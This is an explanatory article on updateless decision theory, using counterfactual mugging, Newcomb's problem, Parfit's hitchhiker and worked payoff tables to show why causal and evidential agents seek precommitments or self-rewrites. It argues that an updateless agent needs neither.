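# Updateless Decision Theory and Tiling: Why an Agent That Honours the Precommitments It Would Have Made Need Not Rewrite Itself

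## What are updateless decision theory and precommitment?

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the plan that looked best before it had observed anything, even when a later observation makes another act look better. Wei Dai (2009) proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. An agent precommits when it takes a step now that fixes what it will do later or makes that hard to change, as someone does by signing a contract with a penalty clause or leaving the car keys with a friend before a party. An agent that follows UDT should behave as though it had already made every precommitment it would have wanted to make.

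### Expected utility, priors and policies

Decision theorists ask which option an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome, and they usually answer that it should choose the one with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the option. For someone who values every dollar equally, a free ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50. The examples below assume such agents, so each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

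Theorists disagree about what "given the option" means. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dependence of outcomes on acts as "causal rather than merely evidential". Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one performs them, so it also counts anything the act is a sign of. If two copies of a computer program face the same choice in separate rooms, neither copy's choice causes the other's, so a copy that follows CDT holds the other's choice fixed while it compares its own options. A copy that follows EDT expects the other to make the same choice, whichever option it picks.

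An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it takes any of its observations into account. Updating means replacing those probabilities with ones conditional on what it has observed. For example, a fair coin has a prior probability of 0.5 of landing heads, and an agent that sees it land heads updates that probability to 1. CDT and EDT in their usual forms are "updateful", meaning that the agent updates before it chooses. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes standard decision theory as requiring agents to privilege the perspective of the present, the time of decision.

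A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, "take the umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it" is a policy, and taking the umbrella is the action it assigns to seeing rain.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case for separating updateless from updateful choice is counterfactual mugging, which Nesov described on LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a version with small stakes. A being named Omega, which can predict the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads, and otherwise pays nothing. The agent knows all of this. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10.

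| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value before the flip | Value once heads is seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | $45 | −$10 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the flip, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and refusing has an expected value of $0. After the coin lands heads, an updateful agent refuses to pay because it knows it won't receive the $100, and paying would only lose it $10. This holds under both CDT and EDT, because once the agent has ruled out tails, paying neither causes it to receive the $100 nor gives it any evidence that it will.

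In Nesov's version, the sums are larger and heads and tails are swapped. Omega requests $100 on tails and gives a reward of $10,000 on heads, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Nesov also specified that Omega is honest, that the agent will never meet it again, and that the coin is deterministic. The agent therefore cannot justify paying by appealing to future dealings with Omega or to many parallel worlds where the coin fell differently.

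The problem arises even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. Suppose that on tails Omega predicts the agent correctly with probability r. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 50r − 5 dollars and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 50(1 − r) dollars, so paying is better whenever r is above 0.55.

The case is uncomfortable because the agent who pays never gets anything back. LessWrong's reference page *Counterfactual Mugging* classes the problem as "mixed-upside" because the benefits of updateless choice go to the agent's other possible selves. Demski and colleagues compare the updateless attitude to a utilitarian's. The agent gives up $10 in the heads world because the total across its possible selves is larger if it does.

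### Precommitment

If the agent learns about the game before the coin is flipped, it can bind itself to pay. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it fails to pay Omega. At the smaller stakes, a $50 penalty would be enough. If the coin lands heads, the agent must then lose either $10 or $50, so even an updateful agent pays Omega. The contract raises the game's value to such an agent from $0 to $45, so the agent should be willing to spend up to $45 to arrange it.

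People more often bind themselves because they expect their preferences to change. The LessWrong wiki's entry on UDT begins with hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which rewards lose value steeply with delay, so someone who plans in the evening to get up early may prefer a few more minutes of sleep when the alarm rings. In counterfactual mugging, the agent wants money throughout and only its information changes, but the choice it would commit to early still differs from the one it makes in the moment. The entry counts both cases as dynamic inconsistency, which means failing to carry out the plan one earlier judged best.

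Almost anyone would sign the contract before the flip, though the wiki entry notes an exception that depends on timing. An EDT agent signs at any point before it learns how the coin fell, provided it regards its decision as strong evidence about Omega's prediction, as the usual set-up assumes. A CDT agent signs only if Omega has not yet made the scan or copy it uses for the prediction. After that, the agent believes it cannot influence the prediction, so it declines even if the coin hasn't landed. All of this assumes that the agent gives no probability to being the simulated copy inside Omega's prediction. If it takes that possibility seriously, CDT and EDT can lead it to pay after all.

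Precommitment also matters where nobody has Omega's powers. In another example from the LessWrong entry, Alice tells Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals something small. Carrying out the threat would now take effort and gain her nothing, so an updateful Alice lets the matter go. If Bob foresaw this, he had no reason not to steal. The threat would have deterred him if Alice could have bound herself to it. UDT has her carry out the threat without any binding, as long as Bob is unlikely enough to steal from people who follow through on their threats, because she will then seldom have to carry it out.

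Philosophers have debated precommitment under the name "binding". Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) described how standard decision theory leads agents who cannot bind themselves into disastrous sequences of choices. They still defended the theory, arguing that a disaster which strikes only agents unable to bind themselves does not count against the rule those agents follow. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected.

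In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it has to decide whether to pay without having had a chance to precommit.

### The updateless rule

An agent that follows UDT pays. It asks which response to its present situation it would have chosen to bind itself to, had it thought of the situation in advance, and then gives that response. Dai's original version of the theory, which later writers call UDT 1.0, picks the best response to one observation at a time. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, lightly simplified:

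π∗(o) = argmax over a ∈ Aₒ of Eₚ(u | π∗(o) = a)

Here o is what the agent observes, including its memories, and Aₒ is the set of actions open to it when it observes o. The agent's actual policy is π∗, so π∗(o) is what it does on observing o. Utility is u, the prior is p, and Eₚ(u | …) is the expected utility, computed from the prior, supposing that what follows the bar is true. "Argmax" selects the action a with the highest expected utility. The supposition "π∗(o) = a" means "on observing o, I do a". The agent has not yet worked out what it does, so it can suppose this of each action in turn.

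An EDT agent would use almost the same formula:

argmax over a ∈ Aₒ of Eₚ(u | π∗(o) = a, and o is what I observe)

The added clause is the update on the observation o. Let o be Omega's request after heads. With the clause, the expected value is −10 for paying and 0 for refusing. Without it, tails keeps its prior probability of 0.5, so the expected value is 45 for paying and 0 for refusing. A CDT agent also conditions on the observation, but it treats its act as an outside intervention, cut off from whatever led up to it. UDT, like EDT, does not treat the act this way.

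Despite its name, an updateless agent does respond to what it sees. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic score rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the share of red balls among those that remain, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 if the first ball was red. An agent that updated its probabilities would give the same answers, but the updateless agent gives them because they are part of the policy with the best expected score under its prior.

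An updateless agent makes the same choices as one that updates first whenever neither the probability of an observation, nor what the agent gets after it, depends on what the agent would do after any other observation. The prior value of a policy is then a sum with one term for each observation, so the agent maximises the sum by maximising each term separately. This is equivalent to updating on the observation and then choosing. Counterfactual mugging violates the condition because the payment on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads.

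UDT 1.1, Dai's revision, replaces the choice of a single response with the choice of a whole policy:

π∗ = argmax over π ∈ Π of Eₚ(u | π∗ = π)

The set Π contains every policy available to the agent. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states this as an algorithm. For each possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the algorithm multiplies the utility of each possible history of the world by the probability that it would come about if the agent implemented f, and adds the results. It keeps the mapping with the highest total. When an input arrives, it returns the output that this mapping assigns, without calculating expected utility again.

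In counterfactual mugging, the agent has only one real choice, and paying has a value of $45 under both rules. The rules can lead to different choices when an agent must respond to several observations, because an agent that follows UDT 1.0 may fail to coordinate its responses. UDT 1.1 fixes this but requires a much larger search. An agent with two actions for each of 20 possible observations has 2²⁰ policies to compare, a little over a million.

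### Origins

A reader's comment on LessWrong traces a version of the puzzle to a certain Korff, whose ideas the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007. In Korff's version, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. Nesov's post followed on 19 March 2009. At that time Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the forum, was developing what he called timeless decision theory. He wanted it to be reflectively consistent, among other things, meaning that it would not recommend replacing itself with another theory. He had published few details. Dai saw little hope that the rest would appear soon, so in August 2009 he set out to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own.

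Dai asked his readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and to a string of data containing all its memories and observations. He treated the world as a program that runs the algorithm as a subroutine, so choosing an output determines how every program that calls the algorithm on that input will run. He wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. On heads, it loses the $100 if its algorithm returns "give" for the input "heads"; on tails, it gains $10,000 if Omega predicts that the algorithm would return "give" for that same input. With an accurate predictor and equal weights on the two runs, an algorithm that gives ends with $5,050 on average and one that refuses ends with $100, a difference equal to Nesov's $4,950. The calculation never sets the probability of tails to zero, even though the input is "heads".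 Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the consequences of each output, and he listed the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. In February 2010 he published the change that produced UDT 1.1 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

Demski and colleagues remark that UDT should, at least intuitively, leave an agent with no need for commitments. The agent pays Omega without a contract, and it would gain nothing by rewriting its own code to guarantee payment. This suggests a stronger claim, that if a UDT agent already honours every precommitment it would have wanted to make, it has no motive to turn itself into another kind of agent. In that sense, the theory "tiles". The claim circulated for years as an intuition, and Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem to support it before their own paper of March 2025.

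## Why do other decision theories tell agents to bind or rewrite themselves?

An agent that updates before it chooses may reverse its ranking of two options after an observation. If it foresees the reversal, it does better by its current ranking if it restricts its later choice, and it should be willing to give up some utility to do so. CDT and EDT agents are both dynamically inconsistent in this way, but in different situations, so they seek different commitments.

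### Why the ranking changes

Economists encountered the problem first. Alfred Marshall noticed that poor households bought coal and alcohol in small amounts even though larger amounts would have been cheaper. But according to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Robert Strotz was the first theorist to trace the need for commitment to an inconsistency in how people discount delayed rewards. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) models a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each future date according to how far away it is.

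Suppose the person can have 10 units of enjoyment on day 10 or 15 units on day 11. On day 0, the person gives the two dates weights of 0.20 and 0.19, so the options are worth 2.0 and 2.85, and the person plans to wait. On day 10, the weights are 1 for today and 0.5 for tomorrow, so the options are worth 10 and 7.5, and the person takes the 10 units. Strotz proved that the person will still prefer the original plan at every later date only if each day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. The relative weight of any two dates then stays the same as they approach.

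Strotz described two ways for a person to deal with a reversal he foresees. He can precommit, as Strotz did when he had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he gave up interest by doing so. If he cannot precommit, he can plan consistently, which means choosing the best plan among those he will actually follow.

In the problems decision theorists discuss, the agent's utilities stay fixed while its information changes. Before it observes o, the agent judges a plan by the results in every possible course of events, weighted by probability. Afterwards it counts only those in which o occurs. An act that lowers utility if o occurs and raises it by more if o doesn't occur will therefore look good before the observation and bad after it. CDT agents can also reverse their ranking of plans without learning anything, because they may lose the ability to causally influence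 an outcome.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the predictor is right 99% of the time. An EDT agent then expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 from one-boxing and 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes. A CDT agent reasons that the opaque box is already full or empty, and that two-boxing yields $1,000 more in either case, so it two-boxes.

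Suppose the predictor scans the agent on Friday and offers the boxes on Saturday. On Thursday, a CDT agent can foresee that it will take both boxes and probably find only $1,000. If it binds itself to take one box, the scan will detect this and the predictor will probably put in the million. The agent should pay up to $979,000 for the binding, the difference between its expected winnings with it ($990,000) and without it ($11,000). Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT on his blog, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can make this commitment before the prediction should do so. After Friday's scan, the agent thinks the same commitment would lose it $1,000. If it had bound itself on Thursday, it would pay up to $1,000 on Saturday to be free again.

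An EDT agent doesn't need to bind itself in the standard Newcomb's problem, because it takes one box anyway. But suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the million. Once the agent sees the million, leaving the $1,000 is no longer evidence of a better outcome, so EDT tells it to take both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that EDT therefore recommends paying for a commitment to one-box at any time before the agent sees the contents, even after the predictor has filled the boxes, because the commitment is evidence about what she put in them. CDT recommends the commitment only before the predictor scans the agent.

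### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem (1984) poses the same difficulty without boxes. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert with no money on him. She reads faces well, and she will take him to town only if she predicts he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive. He cares only about himself, values his life at $1,000,000 and will never see her again.

Once the hitchhiker is in town, he would keep his money under both CDT and EDT. Paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened, and it gives him no further evidence of a rescue he already knows about. A driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert, so when she stops her car, he would gladly bind himself to pay her $1,000 later. A CDT agent stops wanting to bind himself once she has read his face, while an EDT agent wants to until he learns what she decided. Suppose he fainted while she was deciding and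 woke in the dark, unsure whether he was in her car or on the sand. An EDT agent would still want to promise the money, because the promise would be evidence that he was in the car, but a CDT agent would see no point in it.

### What a commitment is worth

In counterfactual mugging, an updateful agent should accept any fee below $45 for a contract that binds it to pay, if it can sign before the scan. At a fee of $30, the agent ends up $40 poorer on heads and $70 richer on tails, an average gain of $15. If Omega predicts correctly on tails with probability r, the highest acceptable fee falls to 100r − 55 dollars, or $35 at 90% accuracy.

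Between the scan and the flip, the contract is still worth $45 to an EDT agent, but it is worth −$5 to a CDT agent, half of the $10 it might lose. After seeing heads, either agent would pay up to $10 to be released from the contract.

An EDT agent may also need to bind itself to refuse a payment. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI system that trades shares and gives a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts how the system would respond to a request for $100 million. He sends the request only if there is no scandal and he predicts the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts it will refuse. The message explains all this.

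When the message arrives, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Before any message arrives, however, the agent calculates that refusing is the better policy. A policy of refusing loses $150 million with probability 0.004, an expected loss of $0.6 million. A policy of paying has the same expected loss from the scandal, plus a 99.6% chance of paying $100 million, for a total expected loss of $100.2 million. An EDT agent that expects the researcher to try this should therefore pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse. A CDT agent refuses without binding itself, because it sees that payment has no effect on the scandal.

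| Problem | When a CDT agent wants to bind itself | When an EDT agent wants to bind itself |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Before the scan | Never, since it one-boxes anyway |
| Newcomb's problem, both boxes transparent | Before the scan | Until it sees the contents |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Until the driver reads its face | Until it learns what she decided |
| Counterfactual mugging | Before the scan | Until it learns how the coin fell |
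| The researcher's request for $100 million | Never, since it refuses anyway | Until the message arrives |

### Paying to avoid a choice

A CDT agent's need for commitment can cost it money even when it could walk away without loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this with their Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is correct with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no random device that she can't predict.

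Whichever box the buyer chooses, it holds the $3 with probability 0.25. The seller expects to make 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25, and the buyer expects to lose the same amount, so an EDT agent buys nothing. A CDT agent ignores the evidence his own choice gives about the seller's prediction. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys. After paying, he takes his choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

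The seller can profit even if she predicts correctly only 55% of the time, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least $0.05 from the better-looking box after paying for it, while the seller expects to make about $0.055.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she will cancel Tuesday's offer. He cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes, and he foresees that on Tuesday he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, when he could have declined both offers and lost nothing. In Strotz's terms he is planning consistently, choosing the best plan that he will actually follow. An EDT agent who knew on Monday that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

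If the buyer could bind himself on Monday, he would avoid the sure loss, because committing to buy nothing is free. But the seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so a CDT agent on Monday treats their contents as fixed, just as he will on Tuesday. He would rather commit to buying the box that looks better to him, and would still lose $0.25 on average. He would commit to buying nothing only if he could do so before the seller made the prediction on Sunday.

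A defender of CDT can reply that an agent's recommendations ought to change when its situation does. In Newcomb's problem, a commitment affects the contents of the box only if it is made before the scan, so an agent can reasonably want to commit before the scan but not after. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this for Newcomb's problem, and add that supporters of EDT could hardly object, since EDT agents change their minds in a similar way when they look into transparent boxes. They deny that the reply applies to the buyer, because he loses no influence over the boxes between Monday and Tuesday. He pays on Monday because he then treats his Tuesday choice as an event to predict, whereas on Tuesday he treats it as a free choice and holds the contents of the boxes fixed.

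Schwarz, who discusses the case in *More troublesome sequential choices*, reads CDT differently. He assumes that defenders of CDT should permit an act only if it is "ratifiable", meaning that it still has the highest expected utility once the agent supposes that he will choose it. Neither purchase is ratifiable, because a buyer who settles on box 1 should expect the money to be in box 2, and vice versa. Declining isn't ratifiable either, because an agent who settles on it should expect both boxes to be full. Schwarz holds that when no act is ratifiable, the agent should remain in a stable state of indecision. On the same blog, *Dicing with death* gives a reason for this in a similar problem, in which Death probably waits in whichever city the agent chooses. As the agent leans towards one city, the probabilities that made it attractive change, and the other city starts to look better.

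If the buyer is evenly torn between the boxes and the seller can only guess which he will take, he makes $0.50 on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. The ratifiability reading therefore helps him only if he is unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that a seller with the source code of a deterministic program can predict what it will do, however it deliberates. They also consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise.

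### What the agent turns itself into

Willpower would not solve the problem for a CDT agent. Meacham distinguishes binding as an extra option, such as a contract or device that lets the agent choose a plan's outcome directly, from binding as extra resolve, which lets the agent make a plan and stick to it. Meacham points out that resolve cannot improve the results of an agent that always follows standard decision theory, because sticking to a plan that the theory rules out at the moment of action means no longer following the theory. The agent must therefore find an outside device or replace its own way of choosing.

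Soares and Fallenstein work through the second possibility for a CDT agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4.

At time 1, if the agent stays as it is, both copies will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite. If the agent doesn't rewrite itself then, at time 3 each copy regards the other's behaviour as beyond its influence. Defecting brings 1 more than cooperating whatever the other copy does, so neither copy rewrites itself. The agent's goals have not changed, but a rewrite at time 3 would no longer change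 the other copy.

Soares and Fallenstein say that a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t will become an agent that always does what would have been best by a causal calculation made at time t. A successor theory is the way of choosing that an agent would adopt if it could rewrite itself, and writers on LessWrong call CDT's successor theory "son-of-CDT". Arbital's *Son of CDT* applies this theory to Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if Omega examines the successor itself, but takes both if Omega predicted the successor's choice by examining the original CDT agent. Any agents that the successor builds make the same distinction.

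Whether son-of-CDT treats a prediction as under its control depends more on causes than on dates. A predictor might make her prediction years after the rewrite but work from a copy of the code taken before it. The rewrite did not cause anything in that copy, so son-of-CDT treats her prediction as out of its control. A reader commenting on *Can you control the past* similarly objects that son-of-CDT still neglects correlations that existed before the agent modified itself.

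Soares and Fallenstein show how an adversary could exploit this. In their Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher obtains an AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system can rewrite itself after he has the code but before he decides. If it would use this chance to make itself refuse, he would see that in the original code and not release the virus. But a CDT agent thinks that rewriting itself has no effect on the code he already has. If he is going to release the virus anyway, refusing loses $150 million and paying loses $100 million. A CDT agent that was sure of being blackmailed might therefore pay $49 million to avoid being made to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that every successor CDT would choose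 also gives in to the blackmail.

They add that EDT is unstable in a similar way. An EDT agent's successor has a different dividing line because EDT counts a rewrite as evidence about predictions made before it. If the agent has observed o₁ by the time it rewrites itself, it chooses the policy for its successor by

argmax over π ∈ Π of Eₚ(u | the successor follows π, and o₁ is what I have observed)

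The successor will stick to this policy whatever it observes later, but the policy already takes o₁ into account. In counterfactual mugging, the two successors act differently when the rewrite happens after the scan but before the agent learns how the coin landed. The table assumes that the EDT agent treats its rewrite as strong evidence about Omega's prediction.

| When the agent rewrites itself | CDT's successor, asked for $10 after heads | EDT's successor, asked for $10 after heads |
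|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pays | Pays |
| After the scan, before it learns how the coin fell | Refuses | Pays |
| After it learns that the coin fell heads | Refuses | Refuses |

Neither successor undoes an update the agent has already made. An agent that has seen heads judges possible successors by its current probabilities, which give tails no weight, so it values a successor that pays Omega at $10 less than one that refuses. It may still choose a successor that will pay in later games, whose coins haven't been tossed yet. Two EDT agents might differ only in when they learn that the coin landed heads, one a minute before its rewrite and the other a minute after. The first agent's successor will refuse Omega's request, and the second's will pay.

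## How can an agent honour a commitment it never made?

A UDT agent pays Omega no matter when it hears of the game, unlike the successors that CDT and EDT agents would choose. It pays even if it never promised to and may never have thought about such a game before.

### The calculation after heads

Suppose the agent observes that the coin has landed heads and that Omega is asking for $10. Under UDT, it chooses the response to this observation that has the highest expected utility under its prior, which also covers histories in which Omega never appears. Histories without the game add the same amount to both options, because the agent's response changes nothing in them. If the prior probability of the game is q, the game occurs with heads with probability q/2 and with tails with the same probability. Paying therefore raises the agent's expected payoff by q/2 × (−10) + q/2 × 100 = 45q dollars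 compared with refusing.

If q is one in a million, paying has an expected value of only $0.000045 under the prior, but that is still more than the $0 from refusing. An agent that had expected the game for years would compare $45 with $0, and one that had thought the game very unlikely would compare the same two numbers multiplied by q, so both pay.

The calculation doesn't refer to an earlier decision to pay, so the agent doesn't need to remember one. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, writes that an agent presumably can't think through every possible precommitment when it first comes into existence. To make all its commitments then, it would have to foresee Omega's game, Parfit's desert and every other situation in which a commitment might help. If it can honour commitments retroactively, it can wait until it meets a situation and then work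 out what it would have wanted to commit to.

### Why a contract adds nothing

Suppose that before the flip, someone offers the agent a contract with a $50 penalty for refusing Omega, at a fee of c dollars. The agent has four policies to compare:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the contract, pay Omega | −$10 | +$100 | $45 |
| Sign the contract, pay Omega | −$10 − c | +$100 − c | $45 − c |
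| Decline the contract, refuse Omega | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sign the contract, refuse Omega | −$50 − c | −c | −$25 − c |

Declining the contract and paying Omega is the best policy whenever the fee is above zero. The UDT agent therefore turns down the contract even at one cent, and is indifferent if it is free. An updateful agent will accept any fee below $45 because it would refuse to pay Omega without the contract, so it can't follow the first policy in the table.

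A UDT agent that were already bound to pay Omega wouldn't pay to be released, either. Suppose that after heads it could buy its release for f dollars and then refuse Omega. A policy of doing so would lose f dollars on heads and win nothing on tails, because Omega would predict the refusal. Before the flip, that policy is worth −f/2 dollars, compared with $45 for paying Omega.

The same reasoning applies to other contracts. A contract binds an agent by removing some of its options or by making them worse. Let Π′ be what remains of Π, the set of all available policies, if the contract removes some of them. Everything in Π′ is also in Π, so

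max over π ∈ Π′ of Eₚ(u | π∗ = π) ≤ max over π ∈ Π of Eₚ(u | π∗ = π)

An agent that already picks the best policy in Π can't do better by restricting itself to Π′, because any behaviour a contract could force on it is one it could have chosen anyway. An updateful agent gains from the restriction because it chooses only its current act and has to predict its later ones, so it can't choose policies in Π that require later acts it knows it won't perform.

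This argument assumes that the contract affects only what the agent does. If Omega couldn't predict anyone and instead consulted a public register of contracts, paying $100 on tails to everyone who had signed one, signing would bring in the reward directly, so a UDT agent would pay up to $45 to sign. Similarly, if Bob can't tell what kind of person Alice is, she may have good reason to post a bond that she loses if she doesn't carry out her threat. She would carry it out without the bond, but Bob doesn't know that.

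An agent's decision to bind itself might be evidence about different things than its later act would be. For example, a predictor might be good at foreseeing who will sign a contract but bad at foreseeing who will pay. A commenter on *In defense of open-minded UDT* says that a tiling argument seems to need the assumption that an act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that would enforce it. The commenter calls this a big assumption, though of a kind one should expect to need in order to justify UDT.

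A contract can also help someone who tries to follow UDT and sometimes fails. Suppose a person knows that he has a 10% chance of losing his nerve after heads and keeping his $10, and that Omega can foresee whether he will. Without a contract, the game is worth 0.9 × $45 = $40.50 to him. A contract that made sure he paid would raise this to $45, so he should be willing to spend up to $4.50 on it.

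UDT 1.0 has its own weakness because it chooses one response at a time. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and asks whether it wants $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent has seen heads and is 90% sure that it would have asked for $10 on tails. Asking for $10 is then worth 0.9 × $10 = $9 and asking for $20 is worth 0.1 × $20 = $2, so it asks for $10. If it reasons the same way on tails, it always gets $10. It would gain $10 from a device that made it ask for $20 whichever way the coin landed. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and asks for $20 without the device.

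### When a UDT agent acts as if it had updated

In most everyday choices, a UDT agent does what an updateful agent would do. Demski and colleagues explain why by splitting its calculation into branches, one for each thing the agent might observe:

Eₚ(u | φ) = sum over o ∈ O′ of p(o | φ) × Eₚ(u | φ, o)

Here O′ is a set of possible observations, exactly one of which will occur, and φ is a supposition about what the agent does, such as "if I see rain, I take the umbrella". Each term is the probability of a branch times the expected utility within it.

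Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain. A rainy day has a utility of 8 with an umbrella and 2 without one, and a dry day has a utility of 10 whatever the agent would have done in the rain. Before the agent sees the weather, the expected utility of taking the umbrella if it rains is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4, and that of leaving it behind is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6. Both sums include the same 7 points for dry weather and multiply the rainy-day utility by 0.3, so the agent can drop the 7 and the 0.3 and compare 8 with 2, as it would if it had updated on seeing the rain.

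The shortcut works because the response to rain doesn't affect the utility of the dry branch or the probability of either branch. Demski and colleagues require only that such effects be negligible. They note that Dai described similar conditions in *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* in November 2009.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent's response affects the probabilities of the branches, whereas in counterfactual mugging the response to heads affects the utility of the tails branch. Suppose the driver reads faces with 99% accuracy, and the hitchhiker is now in town, deciding whether to hand over the $1,000. Reaching town is worth $999,000 to him if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses, while staying in the desert is worth nothing. But he reaches town with probability 0.99 if he is disposed to pay and 0.01 if he isn't. The prior value of paying is therefore 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010,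 and the prior value of refusing is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. UDT chooses by prior value, so it has him pay even though he is already safe.

An updateless agent pays only if the expected gain in other branches outweighs the expected loss in its own. If Omega offered only $5 on tails, the expected value of paying, calculated before the flip, would be 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 5 = −$2.50. The agent would refuse, as an updateful agent does, even though its response still affects what happens on tails.

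Economists usually defend updating by arguing that it keeps an agent dynamically consistent. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proves results connecting dynamic consistency, expected utility and updating by Bayes' rule. The defence works well in the umbrella case, where the two plans differ only in what happens if it rains, so someone who updates on the rain will carry out whichever plan looked better in advance. In counterfactual mugging, the plans differ on tails as well as on heads, and an agent that updates on heads will abandon the plan it preferred before the flip.

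### A coin of unknown bias

An agent may need to use some of its evidence and disregard the rest. Demski and colleagues show this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a biased coin. The agent's prior treats every bias as equally likely, from a coin that never lands heads to one that always does. Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration flips and then makes the official flip. On heads, Omega asks for $10. On tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid, in one of two possible ways.

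In Version A, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration flips it actually saw. Let p be the probability of heads that the agent calculates from those flips. The agent's response to one sequence of flips affects only the histories that contain that sequence, so it can evaluate the response within those histories alone. Paying gains it $100 with probability 1 − p and costs it $10 with probability p, so it should pay if

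100(1 − p) > 10p

which simplifies to 100 > 110p, or p < 10/11, about 0.909. The agent leaves the official flip out of p, although it knows by now that this flip landed heads. If it counted the official flip as well, it would give tails a probability of zero and refuse, as an EDT agent would.

When every bias is equally likely at the start, an agent that has seen h heads in n flips should give the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Statisticians know this as Laplace's rule of succession. Some examples for Version A follow:

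| Demonstration flips | Probability of heads on the official flip | Expected value of paying | Response in Version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | $45.00 | Pay |
| 10 flips, no heads | 1/12 | $90.83 | Pay |
| 8 flips, all heads | 9/10 | $1.00 | Pay |
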